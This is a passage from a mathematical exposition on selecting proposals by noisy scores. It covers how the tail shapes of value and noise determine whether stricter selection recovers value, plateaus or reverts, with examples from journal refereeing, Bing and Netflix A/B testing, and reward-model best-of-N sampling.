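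Heinsalu gives a simple version, in which one noise distribution works for every distribution of $V$ between 0 and 1. The noise density is $1-\tfrac23x$ for errors between 0 and 1, and a constant $\tfrac13$ between 1 and 2. A proposal that scores exactly 2 must have an error between 1 and 2. These errors are all equally likely, so the score gives no information about the proposal's value. At a score of exactly 1, a more valuable proposal needs a smaller error, which is more likely. If $V$ is uniform, the expected value is 0.58 at a score of 1 and 0.50 at a score of 2.

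The same example shows that raising a threshold can lower the expected value. The noise density starts at 1 and never rises, so it can also serve as the tail function of a second noise distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1 with probability two thirds and exactly 2 otherwise. Under this noise, proposals that score at least 1 have an expected value of 0.58, while those that score at least 2 have an expected value of 0.50.

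In these examples, the lower score gives a better distribution of value as a whole, not just a higher average. Heinsalu shows that this cannot happen if $V$ can take any value in some interval and the noise varies over a range no wider than that interval. In that case, either some high values are possible only at the higher score, or some low values are possible only at the lower score. The expected value can still fall as the score rises.

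*A Bias of Screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2019) describes a more familiar setting, a journal editor who relies on referees. Of the submitted papers, 10% deserve a C+, 40% a B−, 40% a B+ and 10% an A−. Referees are right 80% of the time, and otherwise err by two grades, up or down with equal probability. If the editor accepts papers rated A or better, 5% of submissions get in, and four fifths of those deserve only a B+. If the editor lowers the bar to A−, 13% get in, and nine in thirteen deserve an A−. Lowering the bar therefore raises both the number of accepted papers and their average quality. The editor would do better still by accepting papers rated A− and A+ and rejecting those rated A, all of which deserve a B+.

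Raising the cut-off can lower the expected value of what is selected even when value is unbounded. In their online appendix, Lagziel and Lehrer use an error that is $-n$, 0 or $n$ with equal probability. If $V$ is standard normal and $n$ is 25, a cut-off at 0 gives an expected value of 0.27, and a cut-off at 5 gives almost exactly 0.

All of these results depend on being free to choose the distribution of either the value or the noise. For a particular pair, the expected value may always rise with the score even though neither density is log-concave. For example, if value and noise are independent and have the same distribution, then by symmetry each accounts for half of any score on average, so the expected value at a score of $t$ is $t/2$, even when both are Pareto.

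### Value and noise that depend on each other

Reviewers may be more generous to some proposals than to others, in which case the noise depends on the value. In their 2017 paper, Saumard and Wellner extend Efron's theorem to such pairs. Let $h(v,x)$ be the joint density and $\varphi=-\log h$. Under some technical conditions, a higher score improves the distribution of true value if

$$\frac{\partial^2\varphi}{\partial x^2}\ge\frac{\partial^2\varphi}{\partial v\,\partial x}$$

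everywhere. Under independence the right side is zero, and the condition reduces to log-concave noise. Adding the matching condition with $v$ and $x$ swapped gives the full theorem for functions of both.

If value and noise are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, expected value never falls as the score rises exactly when $\rho\ge-\sigma_V/\sigma_X$. This always holds if noise is no more variable than value. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of value, the correlation must be at least −0.5. At a correlation of −0.8, each extra point of score then lowers the expected value by a third of a point, because the reviewers' favouritism towards weak proposals outweighs the differences in quality. Positive dependence tends to be harmless. Saumard and Wellner give examples in which value and noise are each uniform and their joint density is not log-concave, but the theorem's conclusion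 still holds because the two tend to be high together.

Heinsalu cites declared wealth as a real case in which a higher score goes with a lower expected value. In data from Alstadsæter and colleagues, people in the lowest tenth by declared wealth have more total wealth than people in the second tenth. The gap between declared and total wealth is far from independent of total wealth, because richer people are more likely to hide wealth.

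### A curve that never falls can still level off

If the noise is independent of $V$ and has an increasing hazard rate, the expected value of the survivors never falls as the cut-off rises. If $V$ varies at all, some cut-off raises that expected value above the population average, so it cannot revert to the average at higher cut-offs.

The expected value can still flatten out at high scores, as it does under exponential noise. This can happen even when the expected value strictly increases with the score. Logistic noise has a strictly log-concave density, so each extra point of score raises the expected value. But its tail is exponential. When half of all proposals are worth 0 and half are worth 2, the expected value rises only towards 1.762, the same plateau as for exponential noise with mean 1.

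How fast the expected value rises depends on how strongly the log densities curve. When both densities are smooth and log-concave, a step in another proof from the 2014 review by Saumard and Wellner implies that the slope at score $t$ is at least the smallest value, over all $v$, of

$$\frac{\varphi_X''(t-v)}{\varphi_V''(v)+\varphi_X''(t-v)}.$$

When value and noise are both normal, both curvatures are constant and the bound equals the true slope. For logistic noise, the curvature falls to zero in the tail, so the bound doesn't guarantee a lasting rise. If the noise's curvature stays above some positive number and the value's curvature stays below another, the slope has a positive minimum, so the expected value rises without limit.

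## Light-tailed noise: strong selection recovers value whatever its own tail

If the noise is log-concave, the expected true value never falls as the score rises, but it may stop rising. Kwa and colleagues give a condition under which it passes every level in the end. Suppose that for some fixed distance $c>0$,

$$\frac{\Pr(X\ge t+c)}{\Pr(X\ge t)}\to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

and that $V$ has a finite average and no upper bound. Then $E[V\mid U\ge t]$ grows without limit as the cut-off rises.

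The ratio is the chance that an error of at least $t$ is at least $t+c$. For standard normal noise and $c=1$, it is 0.9% at $t=4$ and about one in 40,000 at $t=10$. For exponential noise it is the same at every $t$, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem puts no condition on the tail of $V$, which can be a power law, a normal tail or something much lighter.

### The proof

Pick any level $m$, however high, and compare the proposals worth less than $m$ with those worth more than $m+c$. A proposal in the first group needs an error of at least $t-m$ to pass the cut-off. An error of $t-m-c$ is enough for any proposal in the second. Among the survivors, therefore,

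$$\frac{\Pr(V<m\mid U\ge t)}{\Pr(V>m+c\mid U\ge t)}\;\le\;\frac{\Pr(X\ge t-m)}{\Pr(X\ge t-m-c)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(V<m)}{\Pr(V>m+c)}.$$

The last fraction does not depend on $t$, and it is finite because $V$ has no upper bound. The fraction before it goes to zero by assumption. So the share of survivors worth less than $m$ also goes to zero.

The proposals worth less than $m$ are a vanishing share of the survivors, and their average value can't fall low enough to offset that. The inequality that makes the population average a floor also holds inside this group, so passing the cut-off can only raise the group's average, which was finite because $V$ has a finite average. The group's effect on the survivors' overall average therefore disappears. Every other survivor is worth at least $m$, so the expected value of the survivors eventually exceeds any number below $m$, and $m$ was arbitrary.

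Selection still recovers value when good proposals are rare, but it needs a higher cut-off. Suppose one proposal in a million is worth 10, the rest are worth nothing, and the noise is standard normal. The expected value of a proposal that passes is 0.31 at a cut-off of 4, 7.8 at a cut-off of 5, and 9.99 at a cut-off of 6.

In that example $V$ has an upper bound. The same proof shows that the expected value approaches the top of the range, provided the ratio goes to zero for every distance $c$, however small.

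The theorem generalises a lemma that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in an appendix to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of language models trained against a learned reward. Their lemma covers normal or bounded noise. Bounded noise is the easy case because if no error exceeds 3, every proposal that scores $t$ is worth at least $t-3$.

### Errors that come in jumps

The condition is slightly stronger than having a light tail, because a tail can fall faster than every exponential overall and still be flat over long stretches. A cut-off in a flat stretch may not select for value at all.

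Suppose the error is 100 times a Poisson count with mean 1, so it can only be 0, 100, 200 and so on. With $c=100$ the ratio goes to zero, so the theorem applies if $V$ is unbounded. With $c=1$ the ratio does not go to zero, which matters when values are close together. Suppose half of all proposals are worth 0 and half are worth 2. At a cut-off of 150, both kinds need an error of at least 200, so selection does not favor the good ones. At a cut-off of 201, good proposals still need an error of at least 200, but worthless ones need at least 300. As the cut-off rises, the expected value of the selected proposals keeps swinging between 1 and nearly 2, so it has no limit.

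If the gaps keep widening, even an unbounded $V$ does not help. Let $V$ be standard normal, and let the error be a power of two, taking each value $x$ with probability proportional to $x^{-x}$, a tail that falls faster than every exponential. At a cut-off of 88, the most likely way to pass is with an error of 64 and a value of 24, so the expected value of the survivors is about 24. At a cut-off of 96, an error of 64 would require a value of 32. An error of 128 is far more likely than that combination, and it carries almost any proposal over the cut-off, so the expected value falls back to about 0. The expected value rises and falls in the same way between later powers of two, with a higher peak each time.

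Smooth noise distributions don't usually behave like this. If the hazard rate of the noise grows without limit, as it does for the normal distribution, the ratio goes to zero for every $c$.

### How fast the value comes back

Recovery can be very slow. Suppose that for large values and errors, the density of $V$ falls like $\exp(-v^a)$ and that of $X$ like $\exp(-x^b)$, with both exponents above 1. One more unit of value then lowers the log density by about $a\,v^{a-1}$, and one more unit of luck lowers it by about $b\,x^{b-1}$. These are the marginal costs of value and luck. As in the normal case, the most likely way to reach a score of $t$ is the split at which they are equal:

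$$a\,v^{a-1}=b\,x^{b-1},\qquad v+x=t.$$

If $a>b$, value has the lighter tail. Its marginal cost climbs faster, so luck supplies most of a high score. Putting $x\approx t$ into the equation gives

$$v\approx\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/(a-1)} t^{\,(b-1)/(a-1)}.$$

Because the exponent of $t$ is between 0 and 1, the value in the score keeps growing as $t$ increases, but its share of the score shrinks to zero.

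The next table gives the most likely true value at three scores when the noise is normal, with a density proportional to $\exp(-x^2)$. The last two rows extend the rule to values with exponential and heavy tails.

| Density of true value | Score 10 | Score 100 | Score 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls like $\exp(-v^4)$ | 1.61 | 3.64 | 7.92 |
| falls like $\exp(-v^2)$ | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| falls like $\exp(-v)$ | 9.5 | 99.5 | 999.5 |
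| falls like $\exp(-\sqrt{v})$ | 9.92 | 99.97 | 999.99 |

In the first row, multiplying the score by a hundred multiplies value by only about five. In the third row, each extra unit of value divides its probability density by the same factor, so luck levels off at 0.5 and value makes up the rest of the score. In the last row, that factor gets smaller as value increases, so luck shrinks towards zero.

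Selection does not have to fail when the noise has the heavier tail. In the first row of the table, the noise has a much heavier tail than the value, but both densities are log-concave, so by Efron's theorem the expected value cannot fall as the score rises. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) claims that as a sum grows, the expected contribution of its thinner-tailed part first rises and then falls, and this row is a counterexample. Cunningham's everyday examples, such as a price so low that it becomes suspicious, need noise whose log-density becomes less steep once errors are large.

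As selection gets stronger, the value of what is selected keeps rising if the noise's log density falls ever more steeply, without limit, as it does for every $b$ above 1. At $b=1$ the log density falls at a constant rate, and a value with a lighter tail than the noise stops rising where its own log density falls at that same rate.

### Tweedie's formula

When the noise is normal, we can calculate the expected true value at a given score from the distribution of scores alone. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. The density of the score is $f_U(t) = \int f_V(v)\,f_X(t-v)\,dv$, which is the denominator of the exact-score formula.

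The derivative of the normal density at $x$ is $-x/\sigma^2$ times the density itself. Differentiating under the integral therefore gives

$$f_U'(t)=-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (t-v)\,f_V(v)\,f_X(t-v)\,dv=-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\big(t-E[V\mid U=t]\big)f_U(t).$$

Dividing by $f_U(t)$ and rearranging,

$$E[V\mid U=t]=t+\sigma^2\,(\log f_U)'(t).$$

Statisticians call this Tweedie's formula. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) credits it to Herbert Robbins in 1956 and Bradley Efron in 2011. A foundation that knows the size of its reviewers' errors could apply it to a smoothed histogram of past ratings, without observing any true values. The estimate is least reliable for extreme scores, where there are few past ratings to smooth.

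The correction to the score depends on how quickly scores thin out around $t$. For a normal $V$ it grows in proportion to the score, which agrees with the fixed share. Now suppose that $V$ has a power-law tail with exponent $\alpha$, so that its density falls like $v^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Normal noise barely changes the shape of such a tail, so the score's density falls in nearly the same way, and its log slope is about $-(\alpha+1)/t$. This gives

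$$E[V\mid U=t]\approx t-\frac{(\alpha+1)\,\sigma^2}{t}.$$

With $\alpha=2$ and $\sigma=1$, a proposal that scores 10 has an expected value of about 9.7. If $V$ were standard normal, the expected value would be 5. Under the power law, a proposal that scores 100 has an expected value only 0.03 below its score. Expected luck therefore falls as the score rises, and Cunningham shows that this happens wherever the log density of the score is convex.

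Integrating Tweedie's formula over all scores above a cut-off gives a version for threshold selection:

$$E[X\mid U\ge t]=\sigma^2\,\frac{f_U(t)}{\Pr(U\ge t)}.$$

The average luck of the survivors is the noise variance times the hazard rate of the score. In the power-law example this hazard rate is about $\alpha/t$. If $V$ is the Pareto variable with tail $t^{-2}$ and the foundation funds every proposal that scores 10 or more, the funded proposals score 19.8 on average, and only about 0.2 of that is luck.

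### Online experiments

Internet companies select on noisy scores thousands of times a year. In an A/B test, a company shows randomly chosen users a changed version of its product and compares their behaviour with that of users who see the old version. The true effect of the change is $V$, the sampling error is $X$, and the measured effect is $U$. Each test has millions of users, so the sampling error is very nearly normal by the central limit theorem.

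*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies such tests at Microsoft's search engine Bing. Its preliminary version, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), uses 1,466 experiments, which on average lasted 11 days and had 19 million users. The main measure is the success rate, the proportion of a user's searches that find what the user was looking for. Bing's staff value a 1% improvement in this rate at hundreds of millions of dollars.

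Most changes did almost nothing. The measured effects had an average of 0.001%, a standard deviation of 0.063% and an interquartile range of 0.036%. In a normal distribution, the interquartile range would be larger than the standard deviation. The largest gain was 1.525%, or 24 standard deviations.

To separate true effects from sampling error, Azevedo and colleagues modeled each measured effect as a true effect plus normal error of known size. They assumed that the true effects follow a Student's $t$ distribution, whose tail is a power law with an exponent equal to its degrees of freedom, and fitted the model by maximum likelihood. The estimated exponent for the success rate is 1.15, a tail so heavy that the true effects have infinite variance. Three other short-run measures gave exponents between 0.84 and 1.32. Before fitting, the team removed experiments with any sign of a technical fault,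 because a few misconfigured tests can look like a heavy tail of true effects.

The exponent is still a rough estimate. The Student's $t$ distribution is symmetric, but the largest measured loss was only 0.22%, a seventh of the largest gain. The power law also cannot hold indefinitely here, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

Two long-run measures of user engagement, which Bing's engineers consider more important, gave exponents of about 4. This is weak evidence of lighter tails, because the spread of the measured effects was about the same as their average standard error, so almost all of the variation could be noise.

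For the success rate, the heavy tail changes how much of a measured gain a company should believe. In their 2019 overview, Azevedo and colleagues use a Student's $t$ with an exponent of 1.31, close to their Bing estimates, and a standard error of 0.0224%, typical of a test with 20 million users. The next table compares the expected true gain under this distribution and under a normal distribution that roughly matches the average and variance of the Bing data.

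| Measured gain | In standard errors | Expected true gain, Student's $t$ | Expected true gain, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.054% | 2.39 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.61 | 0.050% | 0.031% |
| 0.150% | 6.70 | 0.142% | 0.059% |

An analyst who assumes that true effects are normally distributed would shrink every result by about 60%. The resulting estimate is too high for the first result, which most likely comes from an ordinary change with a lucky test, and much too low for the third, which is almost certainly real.

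With the same figures, the company should require a result of at least 2.39 standard errors before adopting a change that costs as much as a 0.01% gain is worth. If the cost is five times as high, the requirement rises only to 3.61. If adoption is free, 0.47 standard errors is enough, far below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

A company with a limited number of users to experiment on has to choose between testing many ideas roughly and testing a few precisely. Azevedo and colleagues show that when users are scarce, the better choice depends on whether the tail exponent of the true effects is above or below 3.

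They give a short argument for this number. A test with $n$ users has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ now stands for the error with a single user. Suppose the company adopts only changes that measure at least five standard errors above zero. It will then catch nearly every change whose true effect is above seven standard errors, and the value of those changes is proportional to

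$$\int_{7\sigma/\sqrt n}^{\infty} v\cdot v^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dv\;\propto\; n^{(\alpha-1)/2}.$$

Each additional user therefore adds a gain proportional to $n^{(\alpha-3)/2}$. If $\alpha$ is below 3, the first users in a test add the most, because even a rough test reveals the huge successes that account for most of the total gain. The company should then spread its users over all its ideas. If $\alpha$ is above 3, the first users add almost nothing, because a very rough test is unlikely to change the company's decision. If the company has few users, it should then concentrate them on some of its ideas.

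With an exponent of 1.15, the value of a test grows only like $n^{0.075}$. By this rule, cutting a test from 20 million users to 1 million keeps 80% of its value, compared with 75% in the full fitted model. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the total gain by 18.4% under the rule and 18.5% under the model. A marketing newsletter, *The inequality of A/B testing*, quotes a later version of the study, in which the increase is 17.05% and the top 2% of ideas account for 74.8% of Bing's historical gains.

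These gains depend on the extra ideas being as good as the ones Bing already tests. Some evidence suggests they would be. In one area of Bing, about 20% of ideas failed an offline screening and never reached users, and a preliminary analysis suggested that the screening predicted real results poorly. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to newer products or to other fields, such as anti-poverty programmes, but their 2019 overview cites evidence of heavy-tailed effects at Facebook and eBay.

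Running many small tests can also be the best choice when effects are light-tailed. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, modelled the true effects in three Netflix programmes as normal. They found that, if tests cost nothing and there are enough ideas, Netflix should divide a pool of 250 million users among several orders of magnitude more tests than it runs now. With normal effects, the first few users in a test add almost no value, as Azevedo and colleagues found for light tails in general. Beyond a certain size, extra users also add less and less, so an intermediate test size gives the most value per user. A company with a large pool does best by running as many tests of that size as it can. For Netflix, that size is far below the several million users it typically assigns to a test.

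## Exponential tails: the boundary where stricter selection stops helping

The recovery theorem for light-tailed noise does not cover exponential noise, because each extra unit of error lowers the tail probability by the same factor, whether the error is already 2 or 200. Whether selection still recovers value depends on how quickly the tail of $V$ falls.

### Exponential value and exponential noise

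Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are both exponential, with rates $a$ and $b$. Their averages are $1/a$ and $1/b$, and a higher rate means a lighter tail. Neither can be negative, so the true value of an item that scores exactly $t$ lies between 0 and $t$. Its density is proportional to

$$e^{-av}\,e^{-b(t-v)}\;\propto\;e^{-(a-b)v},\qquad 0\le v\le t.$$

When the rates differ, the average of this density is

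$$E[V\mid U=t]=\frac{1}{a-b}-\frac{t}{e^{(a-b)t}-1}.$$

| Score $t$ | Value has the heavier tail ($a=1$, $b=2$) | Equal rates ($a=b=1$) | Value has the lighter tail ($a=2$, $b=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 4.03 | 2.50 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 9.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

If value has the heavier tail, expected luck levels off at $1/(b-a)$ as the score rises, and value makes up the rest of the score. In the second column, luck contributes about 1 point on average, whether a proposal scores 10 or 1,000.

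If value has the lighter tail, expected value levels off at $1/(a-b)$ as selection gets stricter. With $a=2$ and $b=1$, the population average is 0.5 and the limit is 1, so selection can at most double the expected value. Threshold selection gets close to that limit quickly. A cut-off of 5 keeps about one in 75 proposals, with an expected value of 0.98. Raising the cut-off to 10 keeps one in 11,000 and adds less than 0.02 to the expected value.

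The whole distribution of value among the survivors also stops changing as it approaches an exponential with rate $a-b$. So in this example, 37% of the survivors are worth more than 1, compared with 14% of the population. True values close to zero are still the most common among the survivors.

The plateau is sensitive to small differences between the rates. With $a=1.1$ and $b=1$ it is 10, eleven times the population average. Selection cannot get near it in practice, because only about one proposal in 3,000 scores 10 or more, and the expected value at a score of 10 is only 4.2. The expected value rises to 9.7 at a score of 50, which fewer than one proposal in $10^{20}$ reaches. At a score of 10, equal rates give an expected value of 5, and swapping the two rates gives 5.8. The three cases therefore have similar expected values at any score a foundation is likely to see, even though their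 limits are very different.

### Equal rates

When the rates are equal, the two exponential factors cancel, and every split of the score between value and noise is equally likely. The average true value is half the score, as it is for normal value and noise of equal variance. But the standard deviation of true value at a score of $t$ is $t/\sqrt{12}$, so it grows with the score, whereas in the normal case it is constant. Of the proposals that score 10, one in ten is worth less than 1.

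Suppose value is the sum of $k$ exponential parts and noise is the sum of $m$ more, all independent and with the same rate. Value then makes up, on average, $k/(k+m)$ of any score. As in the normal case, this fixed share equals the share of the score's variance that comes from value.

Value and noise can have tails with the same exponential rate and still contribute unequally to a high score. The inverse Gaussian density, for example, falls like $x^{-3/2}e^{-bx}$. When value and noise both follow this distribution, the exponential factors cancel as before, but the power factors remain and make uneven splits more likely. If both have a mean and variance of 1, a score of 100 is 78 times as likely to consist of 1 point of value and 99 of noise as of 50 points of each.

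Chen, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher-order conditional tail moments for convolution-equivalently distributed losses*, prove a general result of this kind for the losses in an investment portfolio. For a class of distributions that includes the inverse Gaussian, each of $n$ similar losses accounts on average for $1/n$ of a very large total, but a loss that exceeds a given fraction of that total, such as a third, accounts on average for nearly all of it. With two exponentially distributed losses, one that exceeds a third of a large total accounts on average for only two thirds of it.

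### Reweighting by $e^{bv}$

The plateau does not require an exponential $V$. Suppose only that the noise has a tail with rate $b$, in the sense that for every fixed $v$,

$$\frac{\Pr(X\ge t-v)}{\Pr(X\ge t)}\to e^{bv}\quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the threshold formula by $\Pr(X\ge t)$ changes nothing, and turns the weights $\Pr(X\ge t-v)$ into ones that approach $e^{bv}$. If $V$ has a light enough tail, the expected value of the survivors therefore approaches

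$$\frac{E[V e^{bV}]}{E[e^{bV}]}.$$

This is the average $V$ would have if we multiplied its density by $e^{bv}$ and rescaled the result to a total probability of 1. This operation is called exponential tilting or, in *Lower limits and equivalences for convolution tails*, an exponential change of measure. For many common distributions, it changes only the parameters.

| True value | After reweighting by $e^{bv}$ | Plateau | Average and plateau for $b=1$ |
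|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2, equally likely | odds of a 2 multiplied by $e^{2b}$ | $2e^{2b}/(1+e^{2b})$ | 1 and 1.76 |
| Exponential, rate $a>b$ | exponential, rate $a-b$ | $1/(a-b)$ | 0.5 and 1 (for $a=2$) |
| Normal, mean 0 | normal, mean $b\sigma_V^2$, same variance | $b\sigma_V^2$ | 0 and 1 (for $\sigma_V=1$) |
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | density proportional to $e^{bv}$ | $1/(1-e^{-b})-1/b$ | 0.5 and 0.58 |
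| Poisson, mean $m$ | Poisson, mean $me^b$ | $me^b$ | 1 and 2.72 (for $m=1$) |

The first row explains the 1.762 in the earlier comparison of normal, exponential and power-law noise. The survivors' odds of being good can rise by at most a factor of $e^{2b}$, however strict the selection.

A limit on how much selection can raise the odds matters most when good proposals are rare. Suppose again that one proposal in a million is worth 10 and the rest are worth nothing. With standard normal noise, a cut-off of 6 raises the expected value of a survivor to 9.99. Exponential noise with the same standard deviation has $b=1$, so selection can multiply the odds by at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. At most about 2% of the survivors are then worth anything, so their expected value cannot exceed 0.22.

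*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies a similar two-valued problem. A language model writes $n$ answers to a question, each either right or wrong, and a reward model, a second model trained to grade answers, picks the one it scores highest. As $n$ grows, the chance of picking a right answer can go to 1, go to 0 or settle in between. Yano and colleagues call the last case the critical phase. They expect it to be very rare, because with normally distributed scores it requires right and wrong answers to have the same score distribution.

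With exponential tails, it is much less of a coincidence for accuracy to level off. Right answers can score higher than wrong ones by any fixed amount $\delta$, as long as both have the same tail rate $b$. As selection gets stricter, the odds of picking a right answer approach $e^{b\delta}$ times the odds for a single random answer. If one answer in ten is right and $b\delta=2$, accuracy rises from 10% and levels off at about 45%.

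### Normal value and Laplace noise

A normal $V$ shows most directly what the noise tail changes. Multiplying its density by $e^{bv}$ adds $bv$ to the exponent, and completing the square gives

$$-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_V^2}+bv=-\frac{(v-b\sigma_V^2)^2}{2\sigma_V^2}+\text{constant}.$$

The bell curve moves up by $b\sigma_V^2$ without changing shape.

Laplace noise is exponential noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Its variance is $2/b^2$, so a variance of 1 requires $b=\sqrt2$. If value also has a variance of 1, the plateau is about 1.41. The next table compares this case with normal noise of the same variance.

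| Score | Expected value, Laplace noise | Expected value, normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 5.00 |

Up to a score of about 2.5, a proposal has a higher expected value under Laplace noise than under normal noise of the same variance, because most Laplace errors are smaller. Above that score, the occasional large Laplace errors matter more. About one proposal in 210 scores 4 or more under Laplace noise, and selecting more strictly than that gains almost nothing.

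Once the foundation is that selective, it would gain more from better ratings than from more proposals. Halving the size of the errors doubles $b$, which doubles the plateau to 2.83. Averaging the scores of two independent reviewers has the same effect on the plateau, because an average error of $x$ requires a total error of $2x$, and the probability of that falls like $e^{-2bx}$, apart from a factor that changes more slowly. Under normal noise, a second reviewer instead raises the share of each score due to value from one half to two thirds.

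### When the plateau is finite

When the noise is exactly exponential, the expected value of the survivors levels off at the reweighted average of $V$ if that average is finite, and otherwise grows without limit. In the exponential case, the average is finite only when $a>b$, so the expected value levels off in that column of the first table and grows without limit in the other two.

A heavy-tailed $V$ never has a finite reweighted average, because $e^{bv}$ grows faster than its tail falls. So exponential noise does not cap the gains from selection if value follows a power law. Value then accounts for nearly all of a very high score, and expected luck approaches $1/b$, its average in the whole population.

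If value and noise have the same exponential tail rate, the slower-varying factors in their densities determine whether the expected value levels off as the score rises. Suppose that the noise is exponential with rate 1 and that $V$ is at least 1, with a density proportional to $v^{-3}e^{-v}$. Conditioning on a high score cancels the exponential factor and leaves a density proportional to $v^{-3}$, which has an average of 2. Stricter selection therefore raises the expected value from the population average of 1.35 toward a plateau of 2. If the power is $v^{-2}$ instead, the reweighted average is infinite, but the expected value grows only like the logarithm of the score. At a score of 100, it is about 4.7.

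Some noise distributions, such as the logistic, have tails that only approach an exponential. In that case, a plateau occurs if the tail of $V$ falls faster than $e^{-cv}$ for some $c > b$.

### Uniform value: a theorem of El-Mhamdi and Hoang

The first theorem in the paper by El-Mhamdi and Hoang is the uniform row of the reweighting table. They take $V$ uniform between 0 and 1 and exponential noise with rate $\lambda$. Once the cut-off is at least 1, the expected value of the survivors is exactly

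$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{\lambda e^\lambda-e^\lambda+1}{e^\lambda-1}=\frac{1}{1-e^{-\lambda}}-\frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

The selection fraction at a cut-off of 1 is $(1-e^{-\lambda})/\lambda$, so any stricter selection gives the same expected value.

The plateau is exact because the exponential distribution is memoryless. A proposal worth $v$ needs an error of at least $t-v$ to pass a cut-off of $t$. If it passes, its margin over the cut-off is exponential with mean $1/\lambda$, whatever $v$ is. So among the proposals that pass, score and true value are independent, and their correlation is exactly zero.

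El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify this as a weak Goodhart's law. Unlike in the normal case, the expected value here stops rising once the correlation has disappeared.

The theorem is correct in terms of $\lambda$, but its conversion to the noise ratio $\varepsilon=\sigma_X/\sigma_V$ is not. El-Mhamdi and Hoang set $\lambda=1/(\varepsilon\sqrt{12})$, having taken the variance of $V$ to be 1. A uniform variable on 0 to 1 has variance $1/12$, and the noise has standard deviation $1/\lambda$, so

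$$\varepsilon=\frac{1/\lambda}{1/\sqrt{12}}=\frac{\sqrt{12}}{\lambda},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sqrt{12}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For small $\varepsilon$, the plateau is about $1-\varepsilon/\sqrt{12}$ rather than the published $1-\varepsilon\sqrt{12}$, so the loss from noise is a twelfth of the published figure. The correction also matters when the noise is larger. If the standard deviation of the noise is a quarter that of value, the plateau is 0.93, while the published conversion gives 0.59. If the two standard deviations are equal, the plateau is 0.74, and the foundation reaches it by keeping the top 28% of proposals. Funding only the top 1% would not raise the average value of the funded proposals.

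### The limiting hazard rate

Recovery, plateau and reversion follow from one formula when $V$ has a light enough tail. The hazard rate $r$ is minus the slope of the log tail function, so the relative weight on value $v$ is

$$\frac{\Pr(X\ge t-v)}{\Pr(X\ge t)}=\exp\left(\int_{t-v}^{t} r(s)\,ds\right).$$

The integral is the area under the hazard rate over an interval of length $v$. If the hazard rate tends to a constant $b$, the area tends to $bv$ and the weight to $e^{bv}$. If the hazard rate tends to zero, all the weights tend to 1, so the distribution of $V$ is unchanged in the limit. If it tends to infinity, higher values outweigh lower ones by an ever larger factor.

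| Limit of the noise's hazard rate | Examples | Limit of the survivors' expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity | normal; Weibull with shape above 1 | top of the range of $V$ (recovery) |
| A positive constant $b$ | exponential, Laplace, logistic, gamma | average of $V$ reweighted by $e^{bv}$ (plateau) |
| Zero | Pareto, lognormal, Student's $t$; Weibull with shape below 1 | average of $V$ (reversion) |

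Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove this rule for bounded values, using the slope of the log density, which has the same limit as the hazard rate. The rule extends to an unbounded $V$ if $E[e^{cV}]$ is finite for some $c$ above the limiting hazard rate, because the relative weights then grow too slowly for extreme values to dominate. When the hazard rate tends to infinity, no such condition is needed. When it tends to zero, every $V$ whose tail falls at least exponentially meets the condition, and the reversion theorem of Kwa and colleagues also covers some heavier tails.

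*Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums* (Asmussen, Hashorva and colleagues, 2017) uses the same classification in studying sums of random variables, sorting tails by the limit of the inverse hazard rate. Far out in the tail, the inverse hazard rate is roughly the average amount by which errors above a high level exceed that level. For normal noise, this excess shrinks to zero as the level rises, so an error that carries a proposal over a high cut-off usually only just does so. For exponential noise it stays the same, and for power-law noise it grows in proportion to the level.

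The plateau varies continuously between the other two outcomes. At $b=0$ the reweighted average is the ordinary average of $V$, and it rises towards the top of $V$'s range as $b$ grows. Its slope at each $b$ is the variance of $V$ under the reweighted distribution, so a cleaner score raises the plateau most when the survivors differ widely in value.

Gui and colleagues tested the rule in simulations with uniformly distributed value, selecting the best-scoring of up to 512 candidates. They used six levels of correlation between score and value, and simulated 20,000 sets of candidates for each combination of noise and correlation. With normal noise, the expected value of the selected candidate kept rising up to 512 candidates at every correlation. With Laplace noise, no fall was statistically supported, and the expected value had flattened out at five of the six correlations. With Student's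 $t$ noise, it fell at every correlation when the noise had 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although it eventually falls toward the population average as more candidates are added.

Gui and colleagues suggest identifying the kind of noise in a score by taking items known to have low value and plotting the logarithm of the share that score above each level. Items of equal value differ in score only because of noise. A foundation could do this with past proposals that turned out to be worthless. If the plot steepens without limit, the noise allows recovery. If it settles into a straight line, its slope, $-b$, and the distribution of $V$ together determine the plateau. If it keeps flattening towards the horizontal, the expected value will eventually fall back to the average. However, the plot covers only errors that have already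 occurred, so a line that is straight over that range may bend beyond it.

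## Two heavy tails: one large component explains a large sum

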